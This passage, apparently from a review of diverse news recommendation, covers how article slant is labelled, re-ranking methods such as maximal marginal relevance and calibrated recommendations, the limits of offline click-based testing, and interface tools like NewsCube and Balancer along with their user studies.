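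Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when they share a name. In *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), for example, "alternative voices" measures how far the frames of the suggested articles differ from those in the user's history, and has nothing to do with minorities.

### Labelling slant by outlet

Any measure of political balance requires a label for each article. The easiest method is to give every article its outlet's rating, which is available as soon as the article appears. This can mislabel articles, because outlets publish many kinds.

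Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, measured the slant of about a million political articles published in 2019 by roughly 100 leading American outlets. Differences between articles from the same outlet accounted for 70% of the variation in slant, and differences between outlets for only 30%. At both the New York Times and Fox News, at least half of the articles were neutral or leaned the opposite way from the outlet's average. Strong slant was much more common in opinion pieces (43%) than in other articles (2%).

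A feed that balances outlets by political slant can still show articles that lean one way overall. For example, it might pair a neutral New York Times report with a strongly conservative Fox News column and count them as one article from each side. Adding more outlets doesn't guarantee a wider range of slant either.

Outlet labels also affect estimates of how narrow people's diets are. Braghieri and colleagues measured the gap in average slant between the articles Republicans and Democrats clicked on Facebook, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible gap. It was 0.16 with article labels but 0.10 with outlet averages. But Republicans and Democrats who went directly to an outlet's homepage chose similar articles within that outlet. Outlet labels are therefore less misleading for direct visits than for social media, and direct visits made up most news reading in the older browsing studies.

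### Labelling slant by audience

Many outlet ratings are based on the politics of the people who read or share the outlet's articles. Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Curation Bubbles*, calculated such scores from the posts of American Twitter users they had matched to voter records. A score of −1 means only Democrats shared the material, and +1 means only Republicans did.

The Wall Street Journal scored −0.34, close to the Twitter average of −0.39. But its widely shared stories ranged from −0.71, for a report on Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen, to +0.54, for a piece about who had paid for the "Trump dossier". Democrats mostly shared its news reports and Republicans its opinion pieces. About 21% of its stories had an audience clearly different from the paper's average, compared with 5% at the New York Times.

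Moderate scores are the most likely to mislead. An outlet can get an extreme score only if nearly all its stories appeal to the same side, but it can get a moderate score either by publishing stories that both sides share or by publishing some stories for each side. This is a problem for designers, who may well rely on "centrist" outlets to balance a feed.

Scoring each story by its own audience works better. Green and colleagues asked graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to judge which party's supporters 1,000 stories would appeal to. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.75 with the story scores and 0.55 with the outlet scores. (The researchers deliberately chose many stories whose two scores disagreed, so the difference would probably be smaller in a typical sample.)

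Audience scores reflect an outlet's reputation as well as an article's content. If Republicans avoid the New York Times because they consider it left-wing, its articles will get left-leaning scores whatever they contain. Braghieri and colleagues point out that the same news agency report can get different audience scores depending on which outlet prints it.

These scores also take time to collect, a serious drawback for news. *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2022) describes a Swiss news app that scored each article by the average politics of the people who had read it for more than ten seconds, with extra weight for those who liked it. The app couldn't recommend an article on political grounds until at least five people had read it. The researchers therefore assigned 60% of the participants to a group that saw articles in chronological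 order and whose reading supplied the data for the scores.

### Labelling slant from the text

People or software can also judge the text itself. Braghieri and colleagues hired two raters with graduate degrees, who spent about six months scoring 3,759 articles from very left-wing to very right-wing without being told the outlet. Their scores had a correlation of 0.56, which rose to 0.72 after a third person stepped in where the two disagreed about which way an article leaned. Even careful readers differ over slant, though these raters agreed more than the online crowd workers in an earlier study, whose scores had a correlation of 0.23.

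The researchers then trained a language model on about 3,000 of these articles. Training raised the model's rank correlation with the raters from 0.50 to 0.71 on articles it hadn't seen. Both raters were mildly liberal, which could have biased the model. But its scores correlated at 0.83 with those of Ad Fontes Media, a ratings company that has each article judged by one person from the left, one from the centre and one from the right.

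Language models can also do well without special training. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), scores from three commercial models explained 82% to 84% of the variation in people's ratings of 250 American television news segments. Scores from two models with downloadable weights explained about 75%.

A model can rank articles by slant in roughly the right order and still misjudge how slanted they are. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) tested models on 12,000 political articles and found that the commercial ones rated too many as centrist. An app that relied on them could treat a one-sided list as mostly neutral. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' ratings of slant differ systematically from people's.

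An outlet's reputation can also affect labels based on an article's text. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) warns that a model may learn to recognise an outlet's style instead of its slant. Even among articles that people considered clearly partisan, the paper's own model classified just over 70% correctly. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025), telling a language model the source of a YouTube video sometimes changed the label it gave. Braghieri and colleagues hid the outlet's name from their model for this reason, though the text would still reflect the outlet's house style.

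Even an accurate left-right label doesn't identify an article's position on an issue. A conservative columnist may support a higher minimum wage, and a feed that balances slant could still give Dana ten articles in favour of it. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek note that no ready-made software detects viewpoints, and that labelling enough articles by hand to train a recommender is slow and expensive. Frames are also hard to detect. The classifier in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* identified the main frame of 67% of articles in its original American test set, but only 53% in a set of Portuguese-language news. It was especially weak on morality and fairness.

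## How can a ranking algorithm widen what it shows?

Most methods keep the recommender's relevance scores, which predict how likely a reader is to click each article, and change how the service picks from the scored candidates. A re-ranker usually fills a ten-article list one place at a time, with each choice depending on what is already in the list, rather than taking the ten highest scores. Computer scientists call this approach "greedy" because it takes the best option at each step and doesn't revise earlier choices. Other methods change where the candidates come from or add a new term to the score.

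### Penalising repetition

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) is the classic greedy method. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed it for search results and summaries, where several documents often repeat the same facts. For each place in the list, the algorithm gives every remaining article the score

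λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest article already chosen

and takes the highest. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the algorithm ranks by relevance alone, and the lower it is, the more repetition costs.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and there are three candidates: A, with a relevance of 0.90, B with 0.85 and C with 0.60. A goes first because the list is empty and A is the most relevant. B has a similarity of 0.9 to A, so it scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325. C has a similarity of only 0.2 to A, so it scores 0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36 and takes second place, although it is much less relevant than B. The order is sensitive to λ. At 0.75, B would score 0.41 and C 0.40, so B would take second place.

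MMR needs only a measure of similarity, so a service can use it without labelling anything or deciding on the right mix. But if the measure compares vocabulary, two opposing columns on the minimum wage would count as similar, and MMR would rank the second one lower.

Comparing articles by their political labels avoids this, but MMR still isn't designed to produce any particular mix. Heitz and colleagues tried it with their Informfully toolkit on American news, comparing articles by tone and by which political parties they mentioned. The algorithm gave each of five groups of articles four of the 20 places, because equal shares give the most variety. Editors who wanted eight of the 20 to mention no party, as in the researchers' target mix, would need a different method.

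### Matching the reader's past

In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018), who worked at Netflix, argued that someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get recommendations that are about 70% romance and 30% action. Recommenders tuned for accuracy tend to crowd out the smaller interest, as happened to politics in Dana's newsletter.

The algorithm calculates p, the share of each category in the reader's history, and q, its share in the list so far. It then adds whichever article gives the list the highest value of

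(1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × KL(p, q)

where KL is the divergence between the two mixes. (Here a higher λ gives more weight to the mix, whereas in MMR it gives more weight to relevance.) A list with no politics at all would have an infinite divergence, so the method blends a little of the target into q. *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) gives the usual amount as 1%.

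Dana has opened three football stories and one political story, and the recommender scores new football stories at 0.75 and political ones at 0.25. With λ at 0.5, a football story takes first place. Adding a second football story would give a total relevance of 1.5 and a divergence of 0.94, for a value of 0.28. Adding a political story instead would lower the total relevance to 1.0 but also lower the divergence to 0.13, for a value of 0.44, so the political story takes second place. The next two places go to football stories, which gives the list of four the same three-to-one split as Dana's history.

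Greedy selection can miss the best possible list. However, according to *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023), earlier work proved that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best match available for natural measures of similarity between two mixes. This guarantee covers which articles make the list but not their order, so a reader's lesser interests could still end up at the bottom.

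The bigger problem is that the target comes from what the reader has already opened. If every political article Dana has opened leaned left, a list with nothing from the right would count as perfectly calibrated to her slant. Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026) note in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives* that researchers have warned that calibration reinforces a reader's existing biases. The target can also be unreliable, since Dana's rests on only four clicks and one more political story would raise the share of politics from 25% to 40%. A survey also called *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) adds that old preferences may no longer apply. Calibration is therefore a good way to protect interests a reader has already shown, but it can't introduce new ones.

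### Matching the day's news as well

Sun and colleagues' answer was to add a second target that doesn't depend on the reader. Their algorithm, which they built for the POPROX newsletter, still matches topics to the subscriber's past clicks. But it matches locality, the balance of domestic and world stories, to everything the Associated Press supplied that day. It fills each of the ten places with the article that gives the highest value of

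(1 − θₗ − θₜ) × relevance − θₗ × KL(locality) − θₜ × KL(topic)

where θₗ and θₜ are the weights on locality and topic.

To set the weights, the researchers used four weeks of subscribers' earlier records. They trained the recommender on the first three weeks and tried 60 random pairs of weights on the fourth. Each weight could be anything from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and 60 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of pairs. They scored each pair by the formula

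0.4 × accuracy − 0.3 × topic divergence − 0.3 × locality divergence

after putting the three quantities on a common scale. Accuracy here means how near the top the ranking placed the articles people had clicked. The winning weights were 0.6 for locality and 0.25 for topic, which left only 0.15 for relevance. They are the best weights only for someone who accepts the 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which the researchers chose by judgement.

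Weights like these can easily override a reader's preferences. Suppose half of the day's stories are domestic and half are world news, and Dana's newsletter so far has four domestic stories and one world story. The next two candidates are both about football, so the topic term is the same for each and doesn't affect their order. A domestic story with a relevance of 0.8 would score 0.15 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.29, or about −0.06. A world story with a relevance of 0.5 would score 0.15 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.06, or about 0.04, and would rank above the domestic story even if its relevance were zero.

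The locality target follows the day's news, so Dana's clicks can't shrink it. Her clicks can still narrow her topics, and the method could meet both targets by showing her more foreign football. A service could use political slant instead of locality, but it would need a slant label for each article. It would also have to decide whether the political balance of what publishers happened to produce that day is worth copying.

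### Letting editors set the mix

*D-RDW* (diversity-driven random walks) lets editors set the mix of articles and finds candidates by walking at random through a network that links each reader to every article they have clicked. A three-step walk from Dana leads to an article she clicked, then to another reader who clicked it, then to something else that reader clicked. The articles that such walks are most likely to reach become her strongest candidates. A new article has no clicks, so the algorithm links it to everyone who read any of the three most similar articles already in the network.

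Suppose the editors want 20 articles, of which 15 are political and 10 have a positive tone. The algorithm gives each candidate i a value xᵢ, which is 1 if the article is in the list and 0 if it isn't, and looks for values that satisfy

Σ xᵢ = 20, Σ Pᵢxᵢ = 15 and Σ Sᵢxᵢ = 10

where Pᵢ is 1 for a political article and Sᵢ is 1 for a positive one. If several lists qualify, it takes the one with the highest Σ cᵢxᵢ, where cᵢ is the probability that a walk reaches article i. Editors can replace that probability with something else, such as how recent the article is.

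Because the algorithm considers the whole list at once, it meets the targets exactly whenever the available candidates make that possible. If they don't, it can take longer walks to find more candidates. If that fails too, it builds the longest list it can with the right proportions and fills the remaining places with random articles.

The guarantee covers only the totals that editors specify. A list could contain five cheerful lifestyle stories, five articles praising the government and ten attacking the opposition, and still have the required 15 political and 10 positive articles.

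The researchers tested the method on records from 15,339 readers of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. They aimed to give 15% of each list to articles that mention opposition parties but not governing ones, although fewer than 1% of the paper's articles did so. The algorithm met its targets for both party and tone. Greedy KL re-ranking of the lists from three ordinary neural recommenders also met them, and Heitz and colleagues found the same with American and German data. A service that only wants to hit a target mix therefore doesn't need random walks.

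The walks did have other advantages. On the Danish data, different readers' lists had more news events in common, with a fragmentation score of 0.39 compared with about 0.6 for the greedily re-ranked lists. This advantage disappeared on the German data, which contained few clicks. Building the network also took less than a hundredth of the energy of training a neural recommender, which is useful because news lists need frequent updates.

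Accuracy is harder to judge. The researchers measured the probability that a model scores a clicked article above an unclicked one; guessing would score 0.5. The random-walk method scored 0.554 on the Danish data, about the same as the neural models (0.549 to 0.564), but only 0.511 on the American data, where the neural models scored 0.593 to 0.626. These figures are based on the scores for individual articles, not the finished lists, so they don't show how imposing the mix affects accuracy.

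### Recommending what opponents read

An editor's target is the same for every reader, although an article that is new to one person may be routine for another. Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Political Coordinates*, look for articles whose slant differs from that of the articles a reader has already read on the same topic. The topic matters because a reader may lean right on taxes and left on immigration.

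Their software turns each article's title and description into a vector and separates out D(v), the part that predicts slant. The political profile of a reader u is a weighted average over the articles v that u has read:

W(u) = Σ p(u, v) D(v) ÷ Σ p(u, v)

where p(u, v) represents how much the reader liked each article. The method then measures how far this profile is from those of nine "landmark" readers, who represent the average members of nine groups that Pew Research identified in the American public. The nine distances are the reader's political coordinates.

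To make recommendations, the method finds the eight readers whose pattern of distances is most nearly the reverse of this reader's, and then people similar to those eight. It predicts the reader's rating of an article from theirs:

predicted rating = h₁F(h₂N + h₃N² + …)x

Here x holds everyone's known ratings of the article, F links readers to their opposites, N links them to people like themselves, and the method learns the weights h from the reader's past ratings.

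Earl and colleagues compared this with an ordinary recommender that uses the ratings of similar readers. They tested both on 1,000 simulated Americans, with articles scored from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative). Compared with the ordinary recommender, the average gap in slant between what users had read on a topic and what the system recommended on it was larger (1.64 versus 1.00). The recommendations also varied more in slant (0.70 versus 0.50, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1), but users clicked on fewer of them (41% versus 64%).

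For "core conservative" users, choosing opponents by political coordinates produced technology recommendations with a much wider spread of slants than comparing ratings alone. Ratings alone produced 107 articles, all from very liberal outlets, while the coordinates produced 46, with an average slant of −0.91. The method sets no target, so it can't guarantee any particular balance. Its slant scores also come from ratings of whole outlets, which can mislabel individual articles.

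### Favouring unfamiliar frames

*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* changes the relevance score itself. The model compares a candidate with the articles a reader has clicked in two ways, by content and by frame, and adds the results:

score = content similarity + λ × frame similarity

The researchers first put both similarities on the same scale. A positive λ favours familiar frames, and a negative λ favours unfamiliar ones. Editors can change λ without retraining the model.

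The table gives results for news readers in Brazil and Denmark. Accuracy is again the probability that the algorithm scores a clicked article above an unclicked one, here as a percentage. "Change" is how much the frames in the recommended list differ from those in the reader's history, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Frame weight λ | Brazil: accuracy | Brazil: change | Denmark: accuracy | Denmark: change |
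|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (familiar frames) | 73.1 | 63.8 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| 0 (content only) | 78.1 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| −0.4 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| −1 (unfamiliar frames) | 66.8 | 78.5 | 56.3 | 65.5 |

A moderate setting of λ looks best. In Brazil, moving λ from 0 to −0.4 produced most of the change in frames and lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Moving it further, to −1, added less than half as much change and lowered accuracy by another 8 points.

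In Denmark the control hardly worked as intended, because favouring familiar frames changed the mix about as much as favouring unfamiliar ones. The Danish readers had already seen about 12 of the 15 frames on average, compared with about 4 for the Brazilians, so few new frames were left to show them. Favouring familiar frames may also have changed the mix by concentrating their lists on the most common ones.

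The formula also doesn't keep the topic fixed. Some frames are more common in certain news categories, so a reader who has seen a minimum wage rise treated as an economic question might get a crime story instead of an article about whether the rise is fair. The paper suggests adding another term to keep the category the same, but includes no test of it.

### Favouring outlets with mixed audiences

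An earlier method avoids reading the text altogether. Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2022), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, gave a bonus to websites that attract visitors from both parties, an idea related to bridging-based ranking. They placed visitors on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican) and used the variance, δ, to measure how mixed each site's audience was. They then added a bonus to the rating that a standard recommender predicted:

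new rating = predicted rating + 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(δ − 4.25))

The 4.25 is the average variance across sites, so a site with average variance gets a bonus of 0.5. A site whose visitors are half strong Democrats and half strong Republicans has a variance of 9 and gets 0.99. A site that only strong Republicans visit has a variance of 0 and gets 0.01, and so does a site that only independents visit. The bonus depends on how much visitors' partisanship varies, not on how moderate they are.

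The researchers mainly wanted to promote reliable outlets. They used browsing records from 6,890 Americans between 2016 and 2019, and reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. A site's popularity had almost no correlation with its reliability (0.03). The variance in its audience's political leanings had a correlation of 0.38 with reliability, after adjusting for which way the audience leaned. Adding the bonus made the recommended sites more trustworthy, especially for people who had been visiting the least reliable ones. Accuracy fell slightly, but the drop was statistically significant only for short lists.

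The method is limited as a way to widen reading because it gives each site the same bonus for every reader. This pushes everyone towards the same outlets, and the method doesn't check whether any one person's list is varied. Members of the two parties may also read different stories on a site with a mixed audience, as the Wall Street Journal's case suggests.

### Why old clicks can't show how readers would respond

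These researchers tested their algorithms offline, on records of past clicks or on simulated readers. Only Sun and colleagues went on to try their method on real readers, who were newsletter subscribers. If the articles are labelled correctly, offline tests can reliably show what a list would contain, such as whether an algorithm gives three of 20 places to opposition parties. They can't reliably show whether anyone would read those three articles.

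A record of clicks covers only the articles the old system displayed. Suppose the app showed Dana 20 articles and she opened five. A new algorithm would have put a column against the minimum wage rise in third place, but the old one never showed it to her, so we can't tell from the record whether she would have opened it. If a test counts the column as a miss, it may underrate the new algorithm. But leaving out such columns means ignoring the articles that make the new list different.

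People may not visit a site simply because they don't know about it, so Bhadani and colleagues evaluated recommendations only among sites each person had visited. The small loss of accuracy they found is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to an unfamiliar outlet.

The gap in the records can be very large. In the Danish data, a typical session showed a reader 11 articles, and the reader clicked one. The random-walk test chose from more than 4,400. Twenty articles picked at random from that pool would include any of the 11 only about 5% of the time.

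The old ranking also affects the recorded clicks, since people are more likely to open whatever is near the top. Earl and colleagues point out that each new recommender learns from histories its predecessor helped to shape. A model scores higher on those histories when its ranking resembles the old one, so the 11-point loss of accuracy in the Brazilian test partly reflects how far the new ranking departs from the old. The loss doesn't necessarily mean that readers would be less satisfied. Old records also can't show whether someone would gradually get used to a wider list or cancel the newsletter.

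Simulated readers can respond to any list, but only as their programmers have decided. In Heitz and colleagues' simulator, readers by default prefer categories they have read before and items near the top. Earl and colleagues based their simulated users' chances of clicking on opinion surveys. Since 92% of one liberal group said abortion should be legal in most or all cases, a typical simulated member might have a 94% chance of opening a very liberal article about abortion and a 10% chance of opening a very conservative one. The fall in clicks from 64% to 41% follows largely from the assumption that users click on articles they agree with.

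The assumption that readers choose articles they agree with is doubtful, because politics only slightly affected which posts real people expanded in Barrie and colleagues' balanced feed. A simulation built on this assumption may therefore exaggerate how often readers would skip the other side's articles. Heitz and colleagues call studies with real users the "ultimate test" of any recommender.

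## Can an interface encourage wider reading?

Designers can also keep the ranking and change the interface. They can group articles, label them, show people a visual summary of their own reading, provide sliders for adjusting the mix, or have a language model rewrite the headlines. Most of these tools have been tested with real people, so the evidence doesn't depend on records of past clicks. But the trials were mostly small and short, and many asked people what they thought of a tool without measuring what they read.

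Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013), in *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*, distinguish between informing people before they choose an article, while they read it and afterwards. They expect information to affect the choice most when people see it beforehand. A label on an article that someone has already opened comes too late to affect that choice, though it may change how they read the article. A summary of the past week's reading comes later still, but it can reveal a habit that the reader wouldn't notice from any single article.

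### Putting coverage side by side

NewsCube, a service for Korean news, gathers the articles on one event and groups them by the aspect they emphasise. Park, Kang and colleagues illustrate this in *Mitigating Media Bias* with two reports about an American military base in South Korea. One describes police and soldiers evicting protesters, and the other describes the protesters' plans for a rally that could turn violent. Someone who reads only one will get a poor idea of the dispute, even if both are accurate.

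The software can't recognise such differences directly, so it compares keywords. The usual methods of picking keywords don't help much, because articles about the same event share most of their important words. Park and colleagues instead rely on reporters' habit of putting the most important facts first. The software takes keywords from the headline, the subheading and the opening sentence or two. It gives more weight to keywords that appear often, early in the main text, or in long sentences and paragraphs. It then groups articles whose weighted keywords are similar. Their design places contrasting articles close together on the page and gives them a fair share of the space.

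*NewsCube* (2009) introduced the working service and several user studies. In a laboratory experiment, as Munson and colleagues summarise it, people read more stories and explored more aspects of each topic with NewsCube than with either Google News or a version that grouped articles at random. The advantage over random grouping means the benefit didn't come merely from dividing the page into boxes. However, according to *The Web of False Information* (2018), only 16 of 33 participants said NewsCube had helped them form a balanced view, while two were negative and the rest were neutral.

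Another laboratory study, *Does clustered presentation lead readers to diverse selections?*, reproduced only part of the original result. People again read more articles when the page grouped them, and they preferred the grouped page, but they didn't read from significantly more groups. Someone who reads three articles about the eviction instead of one hasn't read more widely. Articles on different aspects of an issue can also share one political viewpoint. Dana could read about how a minimum wage rise would affect restaurants, teenagers and rents, all in articles that favour the rise.

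*Designing and Evaluating Interfaces that Highlight News Coverage Diversity Using Discord Questions* (2023) organises its comparison of news coverage around questions that outlets answer differently. This seems to bring out real disagreement better than matching keywords does. The project produced three interfaces, and ten journalism experts were the first to try them.

DiversiNews, a prototype website, places a short software-written summary of all the articles on an event above the articles themselves. Readers can shift the summary and the order of the articles towards a subtopic, a part of the world, or a more positive or negative tone. This lets them compare several accounts by reading a few sentences of each. Pighin, Alfonseca and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the DiversiNews diversified news service*, tested the site for the project that developed it. Two expert raters considered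 about 65% of the summaries fluent enough and 70% informative enough. But they failed to recognise more than 40% of the summaries that the software had tried to make positive or negative, so ordinary readers might well miss the contrast too.

Sixteen people then used DiversiNews for up to ten minutes. Almost 80% thought summarising the news by different criteria was a good way to bring out different points of view. This is weak evidence that the site would widen anyone's reading. Three of the 16 said that if the summaries were perfect, they would consider using a version without the list of articles, so the tool might lead some people to read less.

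The browser extension in *A Bias Aware News Recommendation System* shows alternatives to the article on the screen, plotted by bias score and outlet. The score is the share of sentences that contain at least one word from a list of slanted terms, drawn from Wikipedia's efforts to keep its articles neutral. In one published example, the reader is viewing a January 2018 article about the United States suspending aid to Pakistan. The system offered a BBC article with a bias score of 0.92 and one from the right-wing site Breitbart that scored 0.68. The Breitbart article was nine months old and about a border fence, and the alternative from Fox News dated from 2007. Readers can't use such a selection to compare how outlets covered the same event. Five people tried the extension, and most thought it could be useful, but its developers consider five too few to be meaningful.

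*Counterweight* (2020) presents a similar extension, which recommends articles with other perspectives on the current page's topic. Its abstract does not report any effect on what people read.

AllSides and Ground News offer this kind of comparison commercially. AllSides places articles from outlets it rates as left, centre and right side by side, and Ground News shows how many outlets of each kind have covered a story. In *NewsUnfold*, Hinterreiter, Wessel and colleagues (2024) write that the two services have shown that such a business is viable, but that there is little research on their approaches.

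Braghieri and colleagues found that outlet labels are a poor guide to individual articles. The labels may also make it easier for readers to avoid the other side. Someone interested in a report's headline might skip the report after seeing that its publisher leans the other way.

### Showing people their own reading

Many people approve of balanced reading in principle but may not realise how one-sided their own is. Munson and colleagues designed a browser extension for them, called Balancer, which shows a small figure on a tightrope. The more a person's visits to news sites lean one way during the week, the closer the figure comes to falling. The researchers used this image rather than a bar chart of the same information because they wanted to suggest that people *should* balance their reading. They thought some users might also treat it as a game, which would work just as well.

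The first trial failed. In autumn 2011, 178 people installed a version that tracked the news stories they opened from the aggregators Digg and Reddit. The median user opened about three a week, and just six people read enough in three months to complete the experiment. The others may have been satisfied with the short descriptions on those sites or got their political news elsewhere.

The revised version counted visits to news outlets and blogs on a list that PBS put at more than 10,000 sites. Each site had a slant score based on its audience, the politics of the sites that linked to it, votes on Digg, or some combination of these. Balancer averaged the scores of the sites a person had visited and converted the result to a scale from 1 (conservative) to 11 (liberal), with 6 as neutral. People who scored below 5 or above 7 also got suggestions of neutral or opposing sites, so the trial can't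 separate the effect of the figure from that of the suggestions.

One group received this feedback immediately, while a control group saw a countdown and had to wait 28 days. The table shows how the average score changed from the 28 days before installation to the 28 days after. A negative number means a shift towards conservative sites, and a positive number means a shift towards liberal ones.

| Reading before installation | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
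|---|---|---|---|
| Leaned liberal | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.13 |
| Balanced | +0.16 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Leaned conservative | +0.83 | +0.99 | +0.16 |

About 600 of the users had been visiting mainly liberal sites. Feedback moved them an extra 0.13 points towards the centre, a statistically significant but small effect. The median person in this group started at 7.3, so that shift would close about a tenth of the gap to neutral. Munson and colleagues calculate that, for someone who makes about 47 visits a week, the shift amounts to one more weekly visit to a strongly conservative site or five more to a centrist one.

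For conservative-leaning readers, the equivalent was about two more visits a week to a strongly liberal site or ten to a centrist one. The paper's reported shift of 1 to 2 visits to opposing sites or 5 to 10 to centrist ones combines the two groups. But the conservative-leaning group had only about 40 people and its result was not statistically significant, so only the lower figures are well supported. The difference was just as large among balanced readers, for whom the researchers had expected none, but it too could easily be due to chance.

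Conservative-leaning readers in the control group moved 0.83 points towards the centre without any feedback. Joining a study about balance may have influenced them, and people whose reading is unusually one-sided one month often return closer to their usual pattern the next. Without a control group, the full 0.99-point shift would have looked like Balancer's effect.

The averages also hide large differences between people. Most of the liberal-leaning readers who got feedback hardly changed, while a minority visited conservative sites much more. The researchers checked traits including personality, politics, age and gender, but none predicted who responded.

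Balancer measured visits, including visits to a homepage, rather than what people read. One visit to a strongly conservative site counted for as much as about five to a centrist one, so the quickest way for a liberal to steady the figure was to open the homepage of a very partisan conservative site. Someone who read only centrist sites could get the same score as someone who alternated between the two extremes.

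*Breaking Political Filter Bubbles via Social Comparison* (Eslami, Soliman and Karahalios, 2024) presents BubbleBreaker, a tool that compares people with other people, whereas Balancer compares them with an ideal. BubbleBreaker copies a person's Twitter feed and adds a red-to-blue bar beside each political tweet. A marker on the bar shows the tweet's estimated slant, and a small globe shows the overall slant of the top 20 search results on the same topic. Clicking on the globe opens those results. The researchers hoped that people who saw a gap between the tweet's slant and that of the search results would want to explore it.

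Nine Twitter users tried BubbleBreaker during a laboratory interview. Beforehand, seven did not want to change how much they read from the opposing side. Afterwards, five of the nine wanted to. Eslami and colleagues conclude that comparison with others can motivate people much more strongly than feedback on their own reading alone. Their study can't establish this because they didn't test the two approaches against each other or measure what anyone read later.

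Comparison with others could also backfire. Some participants were angry when the globe was on the other side, and one felt that "some actions must be taken", such as tweeting their own views more. Munson and colleagues point to a related problem in research on household energy use, where people who learn that they use less than their neighbours may start using more unless the message also includes a sign of approval. Similarly, someone with a balanced feed might see that the globe is far to one side and move towards it.

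*HearHere* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) combines labels on articles with a picture of the reader's own position. The website lists political articles with AI-estimated stances, and readers can adjust the proportion of each stance. They can also write a comment on an issue and see where it falls on a map of comments from liberal and conservative communities. A reader who considers her opinion on the minimum wage moderate might find it among the most liberal comments.

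Ninety-four people used HearHere, a site that promotes diverse reading, for three days. Before and after, they answered questions about how they found and read diverse news. Their scores rose on average, and those who used the site more tended to score higher. But scores fell among people who had both a strong interest in politics and strong views. The average rise is not very convincing, because participants could guess which answers the researchers hoped for. Such guessing can't explain the fall, though the fall could be a chance result in a small subgroup. If the fall is real, the site works worst for the people most likely to read one-sided news.

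### Readers who want variety and readers who don't

In an earlier online experiment, two of Balancer's designers gave people collections of political opinion pieces, with varying numbers of items they agreed and disagreed with, and asked how satisfied they were. Some people were "diversity-seeking" and liked a mixture, while others were "challenge-averse" and preferred collections that mostly agreed with them.

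The researchers then tried to make mixed collections more acceptable to challenge-averse readers without changing what was in them. Highlighting the agreeable items didn't make these readers more satisfied overall, though it seemed to make their reactions to mostly agreeable collections more extreme. Putting the agreeable items first appeared to make these readers less satisfied, possibly because the disagreeable items all came at the end and formed their last impression. Neither change made up for a shortage of agreeable items.

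These differences suggest that one design won't suit everyone. *Designing Technologies for Exposure to Diverse Opinions* (Liao, 2016) recommends fitting the design to the reader. Liao studied two kinds of label for a discussion site. One shows a commenter's position on an issue, including how extreme it is, and the other shows the commenter's expertise. Someone who dislikes confrontation could use the position labels to find moderate commenters on the other side, while the expertise labels give people a reason to read a comment even if they expect to disagree with it.

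The quality of the opposing material may matter as much as its quantity. Resnick and colleagues suggest that an aggregator could set a higher standard for articles that challenge a reader's views and show only the best. One BubbleBreaker user similarly asked for "more civilized other party tweets", and another could read the other side only "in small bits".

To personalise in this way, a service would have to work out who is challenge-averse, which requires data about users' politics and reading. If it showed those people less opposing material to keep them satisfied, the people who read most narrowly would get the least help.

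### Marking biased wording

Labels can also apply to single sentences. NewsUnfold, the news-reading site that Hinterreiter and colleagues built, highlights a sentence in yellow if a language model classifies it as biased and in grey if not. Readers can agree or disagree with each label. The researchers mainly wanted to collect training data, since a single expert label can cost four to six euros. They also hoped to make readers more aware of bias.

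In a preliminary study, 206 people judged sentences for bias in two articles with different political leanings. Those who saw highlights matched the experts' judgements no better than those who saw none. The two groups scored 0.57 and 0.58 on a measure where 1 would be perfect. The highlights may have failed to help partly because the model's labels were often questionable.

NewsUnfold then ran publicly for a week in March 2023 with 12 articles. Of its 187 visitors, 158 read an article, 33 gave feedback on sentences and 13 answered a survey. Almost all of the 13 said the site helped them read more critically, but visitors who stay to answer a survey are probably the most enthusiastic. When a majority of readers agreed on whether a sentence was biased, their verdict matched the experts' 91% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over sentences that only the experts considered biased.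 The researchers did not test whether the site led anyone to read more widely.

Hinterreiter and colleagues cite more favourable research in which the benefits of highlighting lasted after the highlights were removed. *Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024) also examines whether annotations and visualisations help people detect bias. Even if they do, people may not read more widely. A reader who finds highlighted sentences in a favourite newspaper might look for another account. But people tend to see articles they agree with as neutral and opposing ones as biased, so highlights in an opposing article could give them a reason to stop reading.

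Highlights also can't reveal what an outlet has left out. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, 2025) presents a tool that addresses this by analysing which stories outlets select as well as how they frame them.

A warning label on a search result can go further than a highlight by also hiding the result until the user clicks. Jeon and colleagues describe research by Rieger and colleagues on how this design affected people's use of results that confirmed their existing attitudes. Because the design adds a click, a fall in use could come from the extra effort and not from the warning. A fall also wouldn't mean that people had opened more results with opposing views.

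### Who would use these tools?

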